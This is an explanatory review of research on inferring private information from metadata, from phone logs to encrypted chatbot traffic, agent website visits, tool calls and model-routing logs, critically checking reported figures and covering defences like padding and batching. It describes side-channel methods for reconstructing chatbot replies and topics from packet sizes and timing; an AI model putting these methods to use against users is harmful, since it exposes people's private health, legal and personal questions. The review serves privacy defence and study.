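Psychologists commonly describe personality using the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Early attempts to infer them from phone logs were very small. *Personality is Revealed During Weekends* (2019) lists one with 39 people and another with 53. The second used call logs and Bluetooth scans to classify people on each trait with 65% to 80% accuracy. *Modeling Personality vs. Modeling Personalidad* (2019) describes a study of 69 people at an American university that used calls and locations to predict the traits 42% better than random.

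These results weakened considerably when Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen (2016), in *Phone-based Metric as a Predictor for Basic Personality Traits*, applied one method to two groups. The small group came from an older public dataset, and the large one consisted of first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark. The researchers divided people into low, medium and high scorers on each trait and measured how much better their predictions were than a baseline guess.

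| Trait | Improvement, 38 people | Improvement, 636 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 35.3% | 6.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 16.6% | −2.4% |
| Extraversion | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Agreeableness | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| Neuroticism | 37.1% | 5.5% |
| Average | 31.2% | 10.9% |

These percentages are relative to the baseline. With three equal groups, a random guess is right a third of the time, so a 10.9% improvement means being right about 37% of the time, or about 46% for extraversion. The two samples differed in more than size, but small samples are an obvious possible explanation for the difference in results, because a flexible method can easily fit quirks specific to 38 people. The predictions held up best for extraversion, which makes sense because sociable people contact more people. Those predictions relied mainly on the number of contacts and the irregularity of calls and texts, but they also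 used the number of Facebook friends.

Nurek and colleagues reported more impressive results when predicting the personalities of 115 of their students from the timing of outgoing calls and texts. On a scale from one to five, their typical error was about 0.24 points for agreeableness and 0.56 for openness. They compared this with an earlier study's error of about 0.7 and with predictions from the students' survey answers on subjects such as health, grades and hobbies, which were only slightly more accurate. Neither comparison shows how accurate it would have been to give every student the average score. If most students scored within a quarter of a point of the average for agreeableness, that would have worked about as well.

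For *Predicting Privacy Attitudes Using Phone Metadata* (2016), Isha Ghosh and Vivek Singh collected phone metadata through an app for ten weeks and surveyed the same people about privacy. A model based on the phone data predicted their privacy attitudes better than one based on personality scores. This suggests that phone habits contain some information about how much people value privacy, but personality scores are a weak predictor, so the comparison does not show that the phone model is reliable.

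### One person or a whole population?

Predictions of personality from call habits can be very useful when applied to thousands of people, even though they are weak for any one person. *Toward Psychoinformatics* describes the correlations between call habits and personality as similar in size to those for Facebook likes, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.43 in one large study. A correlation of 0.40 means that the two measures share 16% of their variance (0.40 squared). At that correlation, if the scores follow a bell curve, a person labelled more extraverted than average actually is about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

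An advertiser who sends an offer to 10,000 people labeled as extraverts would reach about 6,300 extraverts instead of 5,000, and the extra 1,300 could easily pay for the analysis. But an employer who used the same label to choose a salesperson would be wrong more than a third of the time.

The same applies to changes in relationships. Nurek and colleagues compared how well their formula predicted the timing of calls and texts before and after 352 friendships cooled, and found a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. This difference across the whole group does not mean that an analyst could tell from one student's log which friendship was ending.

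The gap between predicting individuals and predicting groups is clearest for wealth. In *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (2015), Joshua Blumenstock, Gabriel Cadamuro and Robert On surveyed 856 mobile phone users in Rwanda about their possessions and housing, then used their phone records to predict an index of wealth. Predicted and actual wealth had a correlation of 0.68, far stronger than the usual results for personality. The researchers then predicted the wealth of about 1.5 million subscribers and averaged the predictions by district. These averages had a correlation of about 0.92 with the results of a national household survey, because many errors about individuals cancel out in an average. A government could use such averages to decide which districts need help most. Individual predictions would be a much weaker guide for a bank deciding whether to lend to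 one person, because a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in wealth between individuals unexplained.

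## Can the size and timing of encrypted messages reveal what they say?

A phone log records each call in a single line. Someone monitoring the network during an internet call gets far more detail, because the call travels as thousands of small packets, each with its own size and arrival time. Encryption hides the packets' contents, but researchers have used packet sizes and timing to spot phrases in calls, detect the topics of chatbot conversations and sometimes recover whole sentences of a chatbot's reply.

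An internet call shows how the size of encrypted messages can reveal what they say. The calling app cuts the speaker's voice into slices, typically 20 milliseconds long. A codec, the program that compresses the sound, then stores each slice in as few bytes as it can. Variable-rate codecs use more bytes for complex sounds such as vowels, and fewer for a hiss like "s". The app then encrypts each slice and sends it immediately, since any delay would make conversation awkward.

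Encryption scrambles the bytes of each slice but barely changes how many there are. McDonald and Bar Or give the rule for TLS, the standard encryption for websites and chatbots:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + *C*

Here *C* is a small constant, so an eavesdropper who knows it can subtract it to find the original length. Some ciphers round the length up to a multiple of 16 bytes, so the eavesdropper can find it only to within 16 bytes. To hide lengths completely, an app would have to make every packet as large as the largest one. To hide the intervals as well, it would have to send packets at a fixed rate even when it had nothing to send.

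### Phrases in encrypted calls

In *Spot Me if You Can*, Wright, Ballard and colleagues (2008) searched encrypted calls for phrases they had chosen in advance. They worked out which packet sizes each speech sound tends to produce, then combined these in sequence to predict the pattern for a whole phrase. An attacker therefore didn't need a recording of anyone saying the phrase. The method identified phrases with about 50% accuracy on average, and over 90% for some.

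In *Phonotactic Reconstruction of Encrypted VoIP Conversations*, White, Matthews and colleagues (2011) tried to transcribe calls without a list of phrases. They divided the packets into likely speech sounds, grouped the sounds into words, and used word-order statistics to choose between possible words. A few sentences came out close to the original, but most did not. A constant-rate codec prevents both attacks by making every packet the same size, though it uses more data.

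An encrypted text message sent in one piece reveals only its total length, which gives little information about its words. Chatbots brought back an old weakness by sending their replies in pieces, because the size and timing of the pieces can reveal some of the content.

### Guessing a chatbot's words from their lengths

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) found that the packets from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and many other services revealed the number of characters in each token.

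Suppose a health chatbot replies, "Your test is positive," and each packet contains the whole reply so far plus 100 bytes of other data.

| Packet | Reply so far | Size in bytes | Length of new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Your | 104 | 4 |
| 2 | Your test | 109 | 5 |
| 3 | Your test is | 112 | 3 |
| 4 | Your test is positive | 121 | 9 |
| 5 | Your test is positive. | 122 | 1 |

The eavesdropper sees only the sizes and gets the sequence 4, 5, 3, 9, 1 by subtraction. The last token is almost certainly punctuation, because even the word "a" normally has a space before it, making it two characters long. The other four lengths fit many sentences, including "Your form is complete" and "Your test is negative."

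The number of possible sentences grows very fast with the number of unknown words. Weiss and colleagues counted at least 880 four-letter and 905 five-letter English nouns, so a sentence missing one of each has nearly 800,000 completions. They used a language model to pick the most plausible one, because these models learn which words tend to occur together.

The researchers trained two copies of T5, an open model, to translate lengths into text, using more than half a million replies from GPT-4. One copy guessed the first sentence of a reply, and the other guessed each later sentence, using the previous guess as context. If the first guess was about a rash, for example, the second copy would be more likely to produce words about skin. Each copy made several guesses at a sentence, and the system kept the one with the highest confidence score.

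Weiss and colleagues scored each guess with a program that compares the meanings of two sentences and gives 1 for a perfect match. They then showed 100 people 50 reconstructed sentences and asked whether each captured the content or topic of the original. Most people thought so when the score was above about 0.5, so the researchers counted any higher score as a success. They tested the models on 10,000 replies that were not in the training data.

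| Result | First sentence | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 53% | 38% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 27% | 9% |
| Every character correct | 13% | 1% |

Weiss and colleagues summarised their results as reconstructing 27% of responses and inferring the topic of 53%, but both figures cover only the first sentence of each response. The threshold for inferring a topic is also generous. In one success, the real reply said alcohol could harm liver function, while the reconstruction said it could harm sleep patterns. In another, foods that help with "mental focus and productivity" became foods that help with "weight loss and inflammation". In both cases, an eavesdropper would have learned the general subject but been wrong about the part most likely to be private.

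The first sentence of a reply still reveals a lot, because chatbots often begin by restating the question. The attack perfectly recovered "The most common signs and symptoms of depression in young adults include:", which leaves little doubt about what the user had asked. The question itself is harder to recover directly because it usually travels in one packet.

The attack relies heavily on knowing how the chatbot writes. The success rate for first sentences fell from 53% to 28% on topics outside the training data, and to 5% when the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text instead of chatbot replies. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 almost never succeeded when they gave it only a description of the puzzle and the lengths. On real network traffic, the attack succeeded with 38% of first sentences from the ChatGPT website and 18% from OpenAI's API, which other companies' software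 uses to access its models. The API put two tokens in each packet, so the attacker had less detail.

### Recovering the question as well

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used language models to reconstruct both sides of a chatbot conversation from its encrypted traffic. The attacker first asks the same chatbot thousands of questions and records the resulting traffic. When a victim uses the chatbot, the attacker finds the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic. One language model then writes a reply like those in the recorded conversations, using only words whose lengths fit the victim's packets, and a second model guesses the question. The attacker can test that guess by putting it to the chatbot and checking whether the new traffic resembles the victim's more closely, then repeat the process.

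The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reconstruction was at least 50% similar to the original, and reported success in about 95% of cases. That rate greatly overstates how well the attack worked, at least for the medical questions. Because these all followed a similar questionnaire format, the examples the attacker looked up first already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the victim's question. After three rounds of guessing, the scores were between 0.94 and 0.96. Questions from two patients with different symptoms could easily be that similar.

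The legal conversations are better evidence that the method works. The first examples had a character-level similarity of 0.42 to the victim's reply, and the final reconstructions scored between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the service, so the packet lengths clearly helped the model find the right words. The guesses at the questions improved less, with similarity in meaning rising from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. The attacker's examples also came from the same collections of medical and legal texts as the victims' conversations, and a real eavesdropper would rarely have such closely matched examples.

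### Detecting a chosen topic

An eavesdropper may only need to know the topic of a conversation. For example, a government might want to know who is asking a chatbot about protests. McDonald and Bar Or designed Whisper Leak, published in November 2025, for this simpler task. It looks for one topic the attacker chose beforehand, without recovering the text.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They put each version 100 times to each of 28 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also asked each model roughly 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora. For every reply, they recorded the sizes of the packets and the intervals between them, then trained classifiers on this data to recognise the money laundering conversations. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training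 data to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings.

The classifier gives each conversation a score, and the attacker chooses how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. The researchers measured performance across all thresholds with the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. It is 100% if every target conversation scores higher than every unrelated one. Random scores would give about 50% here, because nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. Accuracy is a different measure, the share of correct answers at a single threshold, although SecurityWeek's *‘Whisper Leak’ LLM Side-Channel Attack Infers User Prompt Topics* used that word for these results.

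McDonald and Bar Or wrote that the attack exceeded 98% AUPRC for 17 of the 28 models, but their detailed results list 13 models at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. Packet sizes alone were enough for most of them. Google's Gemini models were harder to attack, at 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models were harder still, at 71% to 78%.

The researchers used these tests to project results for rare targets, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall.

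The 100% precision figure is much less certain than it looks. At 20% recall, an attacker finds one target for every 50,000 unrelated conversations, so a single false alarm among those 50,000 would cut precision to 50%. The published figures are consistent with a test on only about 2,300 unrelated conversations per model, far too few to show that false alarms are that rare. For several models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%, which is what one false alarm in a test of that size would produce. McDonald and Bar Or advised caution about these projections but thought the similar results across many models pointed to a real risk.

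The Quora questions also made the task easier because they covered unrelated subjects such as rainbows, plant cells and coding courses. The test therefore doesn't show whether the classifier could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion. That distinction would matter more to someone looking for criminals than to a censor, who might want to catch both.

A determined attacker could probably also do better by collecting more training data or watching the same person for longer. The attack on one version of GPT-4o kept improving as the researchers added training data. If the method has a 20% chance of detecting each conversation on a topic, and the detections are independent, it will detect at least one of five such conversations about 67% of the time.

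Telling several kinds of request apart is harder than detecting one topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested six categories of request, including summaries, computer code and mathematics, on ten open models running on their own server. Using only the packets of the reply, their classifiers identified the correct category 67.4% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 76.7%), compared with 16.7% for random guessing. They often confused code with mathematics, probably because both produce long answers in steps. The test used only 60 different prompts, ten for each category. Knowing that someone asked for a summary also does not reveal what they wanted summarised.

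### Inferring a person's job from the chatbots they use

Many companies now offer agents, chatbots that specialise in a task and can use tools such as a web search or an image generator. Each tool produces its own pattern of message sizes and timing. An image generator, for example, may send a short text, pause and then send a large file. These patterns make the traffic between the user and the agent distinctive, and the websites that the agent visits can reveal further information.

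Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic from 50 of the most popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users can create and share. Their program divided each recording into 1,800 time slots and counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction in each slot. From these counts, a neural network correctly identified which of the 50 agents had produced the traffic 86.7% of the time. It did only slightly worse when the traffic also included agents from outside the group.

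The name of an agent can reveal something about its user even if the conversation stays secret. The researchers had a language model judge what someone could infer about a person from their use of each of 12,432 GPTs. It judged that 3,184 of them directly indicated an occupation, 159 a religious belief, 110 a health condition and 25 a political orientation. Nobody checked the model's judgments against real users.

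The researchers then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used most. They matched each agent's capabilities to the work activities listed for 923 occupations in a US Department of Labor database, and grouped the occupations into broad categories such as managers, teachers and medical workers. They counted an inference as correct if the right category was among the top three.

The first test used 3,306 simulated people in jobs where language models are especially useful. The method was right for 73.9% of them, compared with about 52% for always naming the three most common categories. But another language model had chosen which agents each simulated person would use, so the test partly measured whether the two models match jobs with agents in similar ways.

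The test with real people was small and used no real traffic. The researchers showed 49 people who had used language models before a list of 55 agents and asked them to rank the five they would use most at work. They then added random errors to these rankings to imitate mistakes in identifying agents from traffic. The right occupation was among the top three guesses for 69.1% of people. However, 33 of the 49 fell into just three categories (managers, technologists, and clerks and service workers), so guessing those three for everybody would have been right 67% of the time.

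The results look better if only the top guess counts. It was right for 46.3% of people, while calling everyone a manager would have been right for 26.5%. The method also had no information about which occupations were most common among the volunteers, and guessing without that information would have been right less than 26.5% of the time. People's choice of agents probably contains some information about their jobs, but the study does not establish that an eavesdropper could reliably extract it from months of ordinary traffic.

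Splitting a job between several agents does not necessarily hide what the job is. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. Their classifiers identified the kind of task about 85% of the time from the whole team's traffic, and 67% to 78% of the time from a single agent's traffic. A random guess would have been right 10% of the time. Accuracy fell to 52% when the agents in the test coordinated in a different way from those in the training data, so an attacker would need to know how the team was organised.

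### Padding, batching and what they leave exposed

Chatbot companies can disguise their traffic in several ways. Padding adds meaningless data to each packet, batching sends several tokens at once, and injection adds fake packets at random intervals. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o-mini, one of the models that batching protected least.

| Defence | Cost | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it |
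|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | More data to send | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | Text appears in jumps | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets | Two to three times as much traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These reductions can matter a lot when targets are rare, even though they look small. McDonald and Bar Or thought random padding probably made the attack impractical with current methods. For most of the other models they tested, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. Random delays can also obscure the timing, but they slow the reply and protect less than sending packets at a constant rate.

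A defence that hides only the lengths of individual tokens leaves other clues. To save time, many services use speculative decoding, in which a system drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Easy passages arrive in larger groups than difficult ones. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) ran 50 medical prompts twice each. The pattern of group sizes was much more similar between two runs of the same prompt (similarity of 0.9 to 1) than between different prompts (0.4 to 0.8). In a study by Pouryousef and colleagues, classifiers still identified the category of a request 59% of the time without packet sizes, and 60% of the time without timing.

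The surest defence is to send the entire reply at once, which reveals only its total size and the time it took. Users would then have to wait for the full reply before they could start reading, and few companies want their chatbots to feel that slow.

Weiss and colleagues warned the affected companies about their attack in February 2024, and most, including OpenAI and Microsoft, changed their systems within a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and AI services, began adding random padding. After McDonald and Bar Or sent their own warnings in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some companies declined to act or never replied. The Whisper Leak results all predate these fixes.

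The protection often does not extend to products that other companies build on the same models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common ways of delivering a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. A medical or legal service may receive text from OpenAI's model in batches but send it to the user one token at a time. In a test of such a chatbot, Zhang, Wu and colleagues correctly identified which of ten medical topics a conversation covered 92% of the time. Users of specialised services, who may have the most sensitive questions, can therefore be more exposed than people who use ChatGPT directly.

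Users can do a little to protect themselves. SecurityWeek relays advice that includes turning streaming off where possible, keeping sensitive questions off untrusted networks and using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all of a person's traffic through another company's server. A VPN stops a café's Wi-Fi owner from seeing which chatbot someone is using, but it may not disguise the pattern of packets. Zhang, Deng and colleagues note that such patterns can still reveal which websites people visit through a VPN or Tor.

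## Can a language model work out a request from the trace it leaves?

A research agent is a language-model system that independently visits many websites to answer a question. Some people run one on their own computer so that no AI company sees their questions. The agent then contacts each website directly, so the user's internet provider can usually see which ones it visits. If the agent ran on an AI company's servers, the provider would see only a connection to that company.

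Zhang, Deng and colleagues identified agents from encrypted traffic using only the sizes and timing of packets. Many website names, by contrast, point to a subject. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could use a list of such names to reconstruct what the user had asked.

The observer could be an internet provider, a company firewall or a VPN operator. It sees the domain of each website, such as unicef.org, and the order, time and size of each transfer. It does not see full web addresses, search terms or the pages themselves. An agent is easier to follow than a person because it visits 70 to 140 domains for a single request within a short time. The attack needs visible domain names, so Tor or a VPN would defeat it, although the VPN operator could then carry it out.

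### From a list of websites to a request

The attack has two stages. The observer first chooses requests, runs an agent on them, and records the domains the agent visits for each. These pairs of requests and domain lists stand in for real users' private requests. Later, when a real user's agent goes online, the observer shows a language model five of the pairs and the new list of domains, then asks for the most plausible request behind the new list.

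Jeong and colleagues tested 20 requests from each of three public collections used to evaluate search engines. In the main experiment, an open-source agent called GPT Researcher did the browsing, and GPT-4o tried to guess the requests.

Requests are much easier to guess from some lists of domains than from others. In one example pair, the user wanted to know which dehumidifier is good value for money, and the agent visited sylvane.com, a shop that sells dehumidifiers. Anyone who knew the shop could guess most of that request. In another, the domains included africageographic.com, ukuri.travel and linguafonica.com. These names suggest Africa, travel and languages, but the user had asked for traditional Swahili recipes.

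To score the guesses, GPT-4 broke each request into a goal, a type of source and a subject. It then compared the real request with the guess on four points, scoring each from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent). A language model gave a separate overall score for whether the two requests described the same task.

| Score | Question | Session 2014 | FedWeb 2013 | Dynamic Domain 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
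| Type of task | Do both have the same goal, such as comparing or planning? | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.585 |
| Type of source | Do both need the same kind of website? | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.615 |
| Meaning | Are both about the same thing? | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.430 |
| Specificity | Are they similarly specific, or close enough? | 0.640 | 0.695 | 0.545 |
| Overall | Would an agent end up doing the same task? | 0.415 | 0.305 | 0.190 |

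### What the 73% measures

Jeong and colleagues summarise their results as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. That figure is an average similarity score, not the share of requests the attack recovered. Only the type of task and the type of source scored that high, and only in two of the three collections. An average of 0.735 over 20 requests could come from about fifteen perfect guesses and five worthless ones, or from twenty guesses that were all partly right.

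The type of task is also the least private detail, and probably the easiest to guess. Most people who use a research agent want to learn about something, compare options or plan something, so a guess made without any trace would often be right. The score for meaning, which is more relevant to privacy, was only 0.52. Under the grading instructions, 0.5 means "somewhat related" and 0.8 means "very similar", and the grader should be generous with partial matches.

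Jeong and colleagues argue that a guess can do harm without matching the wording of the request. In their example, someone asks an agent to compare the digital nomad visas of Italy and Spain. They count a guess about how work visas differ across southern Europe as a success, because it would send an agent to many of the same government websites. That seems fair if the observer wants to know who is thinking of moving abroad, but the guess does not reveal where.

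The overall scores are less impressive. The best is 0.415, just above the range that the instructions describe as "only loosely connected" (0.1 to 0.4), and this grader was also told to be lenient.

The scores also come from a cleaner list of websites than a real internet provider would see. GPT Researcher logs only the pages it visits, while a provider would also see connections to advertisers and trackers. Another agent, AutoGen, logged that extra traffic, and its requests scored lower, at 0.565 for type of task and 0.400 for meaning. AutoGen also browses differently, so the extra traffic may not account for the whole drop.

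### Seeing less of the list, or adding decoys

The observer can miss most of the domains without losing much. Jeong and colleagues hid a growing share of them and repeated the attack.

| Share of domains visible | Type of task | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.520 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.515 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.475 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.395 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.335 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.275 |

GPT Researcher visited about 70 domains per request, so 2% is one or two domains. The bottom row therefore shows roughly what score the grader gives a guess based on very little evidence. Jeong and colleagues did not report a score for guessing with no domains, which would have been the proper baseline. Still, the rise in the meaning score from 0.275 to 0.520 shows that the list contains information about the request.

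Adding visit times made no consistent difference. The type-of-task score fell from 0.770 to 0.725, while the overall score rose from 0.415 to 0.455. With only 20 requests, differences this small are probably noise. Full web addresses helped much more, raising the meaning score to 0.620 and the overall score to 0.600. But a full address often contains a page title or search terms, so it is partly content. Encryption also hides it from the internet provider.

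One defence is to run decoy requests alongside the real one. For example, an agent looking up signs of depression might also compare yoga with meditation as a sleep aid. One decoy reduced the meaning score from 0.520 to 0.420, and five reduced it to 0.395. With five decoys, the agent does six research jobs to answer one question, and the observer still learns something.

Visiting fewer websites may be a better defence. An automated grader gave the agent's reports almost the same quality score with a tenth of the domains (8.54) as with all of them (8.55). Most of the visits therefore exposed the user without noticeably improving the answer. An agent could also rely more on Wikipedia and other general sites, since visiting them reveals little about the question.

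### Profiling a user over a week

Jeong and colleagues also tried to infer the user's personal traits. They used synthetic personas, each with 32 traits such as age, religion, income and political views. For each persona, they picked five traits and had GPT-4o write 21 to 35 requests that would reveal them, spread over seven sessions to imitate a week of use. Gemini 2.5 Pro then inferred as many traits as it could from the domains alone.

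They report recovering 19 of the 32 traits for the best of 35 test personas. For most personas, 12 to 14 traits scored above the success threshold, a similarity score of 0.7. With three sessions instead of seven, most had 6 to 10 traits above it.

That threshold is loose for some traits. An age guess loses one point for every 30 years of error, so any guess less than nine years off counts as a success. An income guess can be almost $60,000 off and still count.

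The most accurate inferences also need little evidence. Inferences about health insurance scored 0.98 and those about veteran status scored 0.90, but always giving the most common answer would do about as well, because more than 90% of Americans have health insurance and more than 90% of adults are not veterans. The scoring program also compares longer answers by similarity in meaning, so "without health insurance" would probably earn partial credit for someone who has it.

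Traits that the requests were not supposed to reveal often scored above 0.5 too. Jeong and colleagues took this as evidence that the leak extends beyond what users mention. The scores could equally reflect how well a model guesses the traits of an American it knows nothing about. The trait test didn't include such guesses for comparison, so it can't rule this out.

Decoys from a persona with conflicting traits lowered the median score for occupational traits from 0.90 to 0.68 but did not change the score for habits and lifestyle.

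### Tool calls with and without their content

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a prior-based guess in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*. They studied agents that use outside tools, such as a map, a flight search or a medical database. Each time an agent calls a tool, it sends arguments, which are the details of the request, and gets a result back. The company that runs a tool sees the calls to that tool, and a company that connects an agent to many tools may see the calls to all of them. Neither company needs access to the user's conversation to see these calls.

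The PrivacyTrace benchmark has 1,000 synthetic users whose traits roughly match official statistics for 26 countries. Each user had one task each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. One language model played the user, and an agent carried out the task with real tools from 25 servers. The 4,000 tasks produced 67,950 tool calls, or about 17 per task.

A language model then had to guess 17 attributes of the user from the calls in a single task. For the prior-based guess, the same model received only the list of attributes.

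| What the model saw | Attributes it guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes (prior-based guess) | 17.97% |
| Tool metadata and the order of calls | 14.53% |
| Metadata, order and results | 24.54% |
| Metadata, order and arguments | 27.71% |
| Everything | 26.25% |

The metadata included which server the agent called, the name of each tool and the tool's documentation, yet the model did worse with this information than with none. This is probably because a model without metadata guesses common answers, while a model with a few weak clues replaces some of them with less likely ones. In another test, Duan and colleagues had the model first select the attributes that the full trace supported. It selected 17% of the attributes and was right about fewer than half of those.

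Adding the arguments nearly doubled the success rate. If an agent asks a map service for a wheelchair-accessible route from a particular street to a mosque, the arguments reveal a great deal about the user, but they are also content, because they are the substance of what the agent sends to the service. PrivacyTrace's main result, a rise from 17.97% to 26.25%, therefore doesn't show what a model can infer from metadata alone. With only metadata, the model did no better than guessing for these users and attributes.

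The overall percentages look low partly because four of the 17 attributes were exact identifiers (name, email address, phone number and government ID). The model got 35 of these 16,000 items right, nearly all of them names. Without the identifiers, the success rate with the full trace is about 34%, compared with at most 24% for the prior-based guess. Citizenship was the easiest attribute to infer, with a success rate of 58%, while always answering "China" would have been right for roughly 27% of the users.

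Linking a user's four tasks raised the overall success rate to 32.77%, so a company that handles all of someone's tool calls can learn more than one that sees a single task. Again, the model had the arguments and results as well as the metadata.

Synthetic users may make the attacker's job easier. The model that wrote each task had seen the user's whole profile, so the tasks may fit the users' traits more neatly than real requests would. This makes the attacker's failure with metadata alone more convincing and its gains from arguments less convincing.

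### When the log shows only which model answered

A record can reveal something about a request even if it holds much less than a list of tools. Many companies send their staff's requests through a gateway, a service that connects to several language models. The gateway may have a router, which reads each request and sends it to either a cheap model or a stronger, more expensive one. Even if the company has turned off content logging, the gateway may record which model answered.

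*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six could log the model, time and caller without storing any content, and OpenRouter and LiteLLM did so by default. An employer could therefore have a list of which model answered each employee's requests, while the employees believed their questions left no trace.

To find out what such a list reveals, Chen ran 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations through routers that had not originally handled them. Chen set each router to send half of the ordinary requests to the strong model, then measured how often it sent sensitive ones there.

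Sensitive requests also differ from ordinary ones in length, which gateways often log. Chen therefore compared requests of similar length, using the gap

Δ = *p<sub>c</sub>* − Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* *p<sub>k</sub>*

Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of requests in a sensitive category that go to the strong model. The sum runs over ten length bands, where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the category's requests in band *k* and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of ordinary requests in that band that go to the strong model. If the router treated the category's requests like ordinary requests of the same length, the gap would be zero.

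| Category | Gap with RouteLLM | Gap with notdiamond-0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −33 points | −15 points |
| Harassment | −32 points | −28 points |
| Self-harm | −24 points | −10 points |
| Violence | +7 points | −5 points |
| Sexual content | +10 points | −5 points |

The direction depends on both the topic and the router, so an observer has to know how a particular router behaves. Some of the gaps are also inflated because people repeatedly paste the same prompts into chatbots. About 61% of the harassment requests in the main test had already appeared in the data that Chen explored beforehand. Without these repeats, RouteLLM's gap was 19 points for both harassment and self-harm, while notdiamond-0001's gap for self-harm almost disappeared. The medical figures are uncertain because language models labelled the requests, and in two checks only 70% and 75% of those labelled medical really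 were.

A single routing decision reveals very little about a request. RouteLLM sent about 81% of medical requests to the cheap model, compared with 50% of ordinary ones. About 3.3% of the requests in that collection were medical, and knowing that the cheap model answered a request raises the probability that it was medical only to about 5%.

Routing decisions reveal more as they accumulate, though. Chen tried to distinguish people who often asked medical questions (at least a fifth of their requests) from people who never did, using only a count of how many of each person's first 20 requests went to the strong model. No language model did any guessing. When one person was drawn at random from each group, the count ranked the frequent asker higher 71% of the time, compared with 54% for request length alone and 50% for chance. This missed the 75% target Chen had set in advance. If users' counts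 differed only because of topic, the figure would have been about 83%, so people's routing also varies for other reasons.

A ranking like this is a poor basis for accusing anyone. The test included 179 people who frequently asked medical questions and 2,935 who had never asked one. If the counts roughly follow bell curves, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of those who never asked would catch about 30% of the frequent askers, and about five in six of the people flagged would be ones who had never asked.

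Some routers choose a model by subject instead of difficulty, so a log entry showing that a request went to a health model is almost enough to identify the topic. With such a router, the ranking was right 92% of the time, but Chen considers that an upper estimate because the router's labels helped select the requests that the language models checked.

### Hiding the choice of model

Chen's main defence makes the router send requests of similar length to the strong model at the same rate, whatever their category. Within each category and length band, the strong model still gets the requests that the router rates as most in need of it. With perfect labels, this cut RouteLLM's medical gap from 33 points to almost zero. In a separate test on benchmark questions, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

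It works much less well in practice because a gateway does not have perfect labels. With a lightweight classifier, the gap was still 15 points. Grouping all sensitive topics together also failed, since RouteLLM tends to send some of them to the strong model and others to the cheap one, so the differences partly cancel out. Even with perfect labels, the ranking of users was right 60% of the time, down from 72% on the same users.

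Chen also tried sending exactly half of each person's requests to each model. The gateway follows the router for the first request in each pair and sends the second to the other model. After any even number of requests, everybody has the same total, so a monthly bill showing only the total may reveal nothing. But an itemised log still contains the router's decision for every odd-numbered request. Using the ten such decisions in each person's first 20 requests, Chen ranked users correctly 73% of the time.

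Routers could probably reveal less without giving worse answers. On benchmark questions about medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law, the two routers' gaps were between 13 and 42 points. An ideal router with advance information about which questions would benefit most from the strong model had gaps of 1 to 11 points. RouteLLM was slightly less accurate than sending the same share of requests to the strong model at random.

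### Why a website's name can reveal more than a tool's

Tool names were useless in PrivacyTrace, while two other kinds of metadata, domain names and routing decisions, revealed something about requests. One reason is that tool names depend less on what the user asked. The agents in PrivacyTrace had tools from only 25 servers, and almost anyone planning a trip might use the same flight search and weather service. A research agent can choose from millions of websites, and it picks them because they cover the subject. A router has only two options, but it chooses between them based on the content of the request.

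A language model can also identify what many websites are about, much as the Stanford telephone study used business directories to match phone numbers to clinics and gun shops. A call to a general web search tool reveals less, like a call to a hospital switchboard, because the name or number is the same whatever the caller wants.

Another difference is that Jeong and colleagues' main test and Chen's comparison of topics concerned the request itself, while Duan and colleagues looked for lasting facts about the user. A call to a flight search tool strongly suggests that somebody is planning a trip, but it reveals almost nothing about that person's religion or education. Tool names might therefore reveal the topic of a request much better than they reveal lasting facts about the user, but PrivacyTrace did not test this.

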